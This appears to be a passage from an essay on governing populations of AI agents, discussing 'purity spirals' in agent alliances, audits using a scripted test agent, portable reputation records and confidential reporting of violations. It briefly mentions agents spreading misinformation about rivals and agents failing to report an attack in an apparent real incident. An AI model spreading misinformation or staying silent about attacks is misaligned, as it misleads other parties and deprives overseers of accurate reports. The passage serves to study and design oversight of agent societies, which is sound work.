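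*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that aligning each agent separately doesn't guarantee that a whole population will behave well. It suggests that companies that run agent platforms could penalise agents that spread misinformation about rivals, and could audit groups as well as individuals. An audit for purity spirals could use the scripted agent from the experiment. The auditor would send it into the alliance every month with the same behaviour and record. If it kept 99% of its commitments but fewer and fewer members agreed to deal with it, the standard would be rising, and the auditor would know before many real agents had been harmed.

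Letting agents take their records with them would help moderates by making it easier to leave, though the members who stayed might become stricter. A company that cares mainly about its own agent should still want portable records, while a platform that wants to keep the whole alliance moderate should combine them with a fixed threshold.

Any of these designs could go too far. Agents that fail to report an attack, as apparently happened in at least one real incident, are a more immediate problem than agents that denounce too much. A rule that discouraged all accusations would make this failure to report worse. An alliance could instead protect any agent that reports a direct violation but keep the report confidential, so that the agent can't use it to attract partners.
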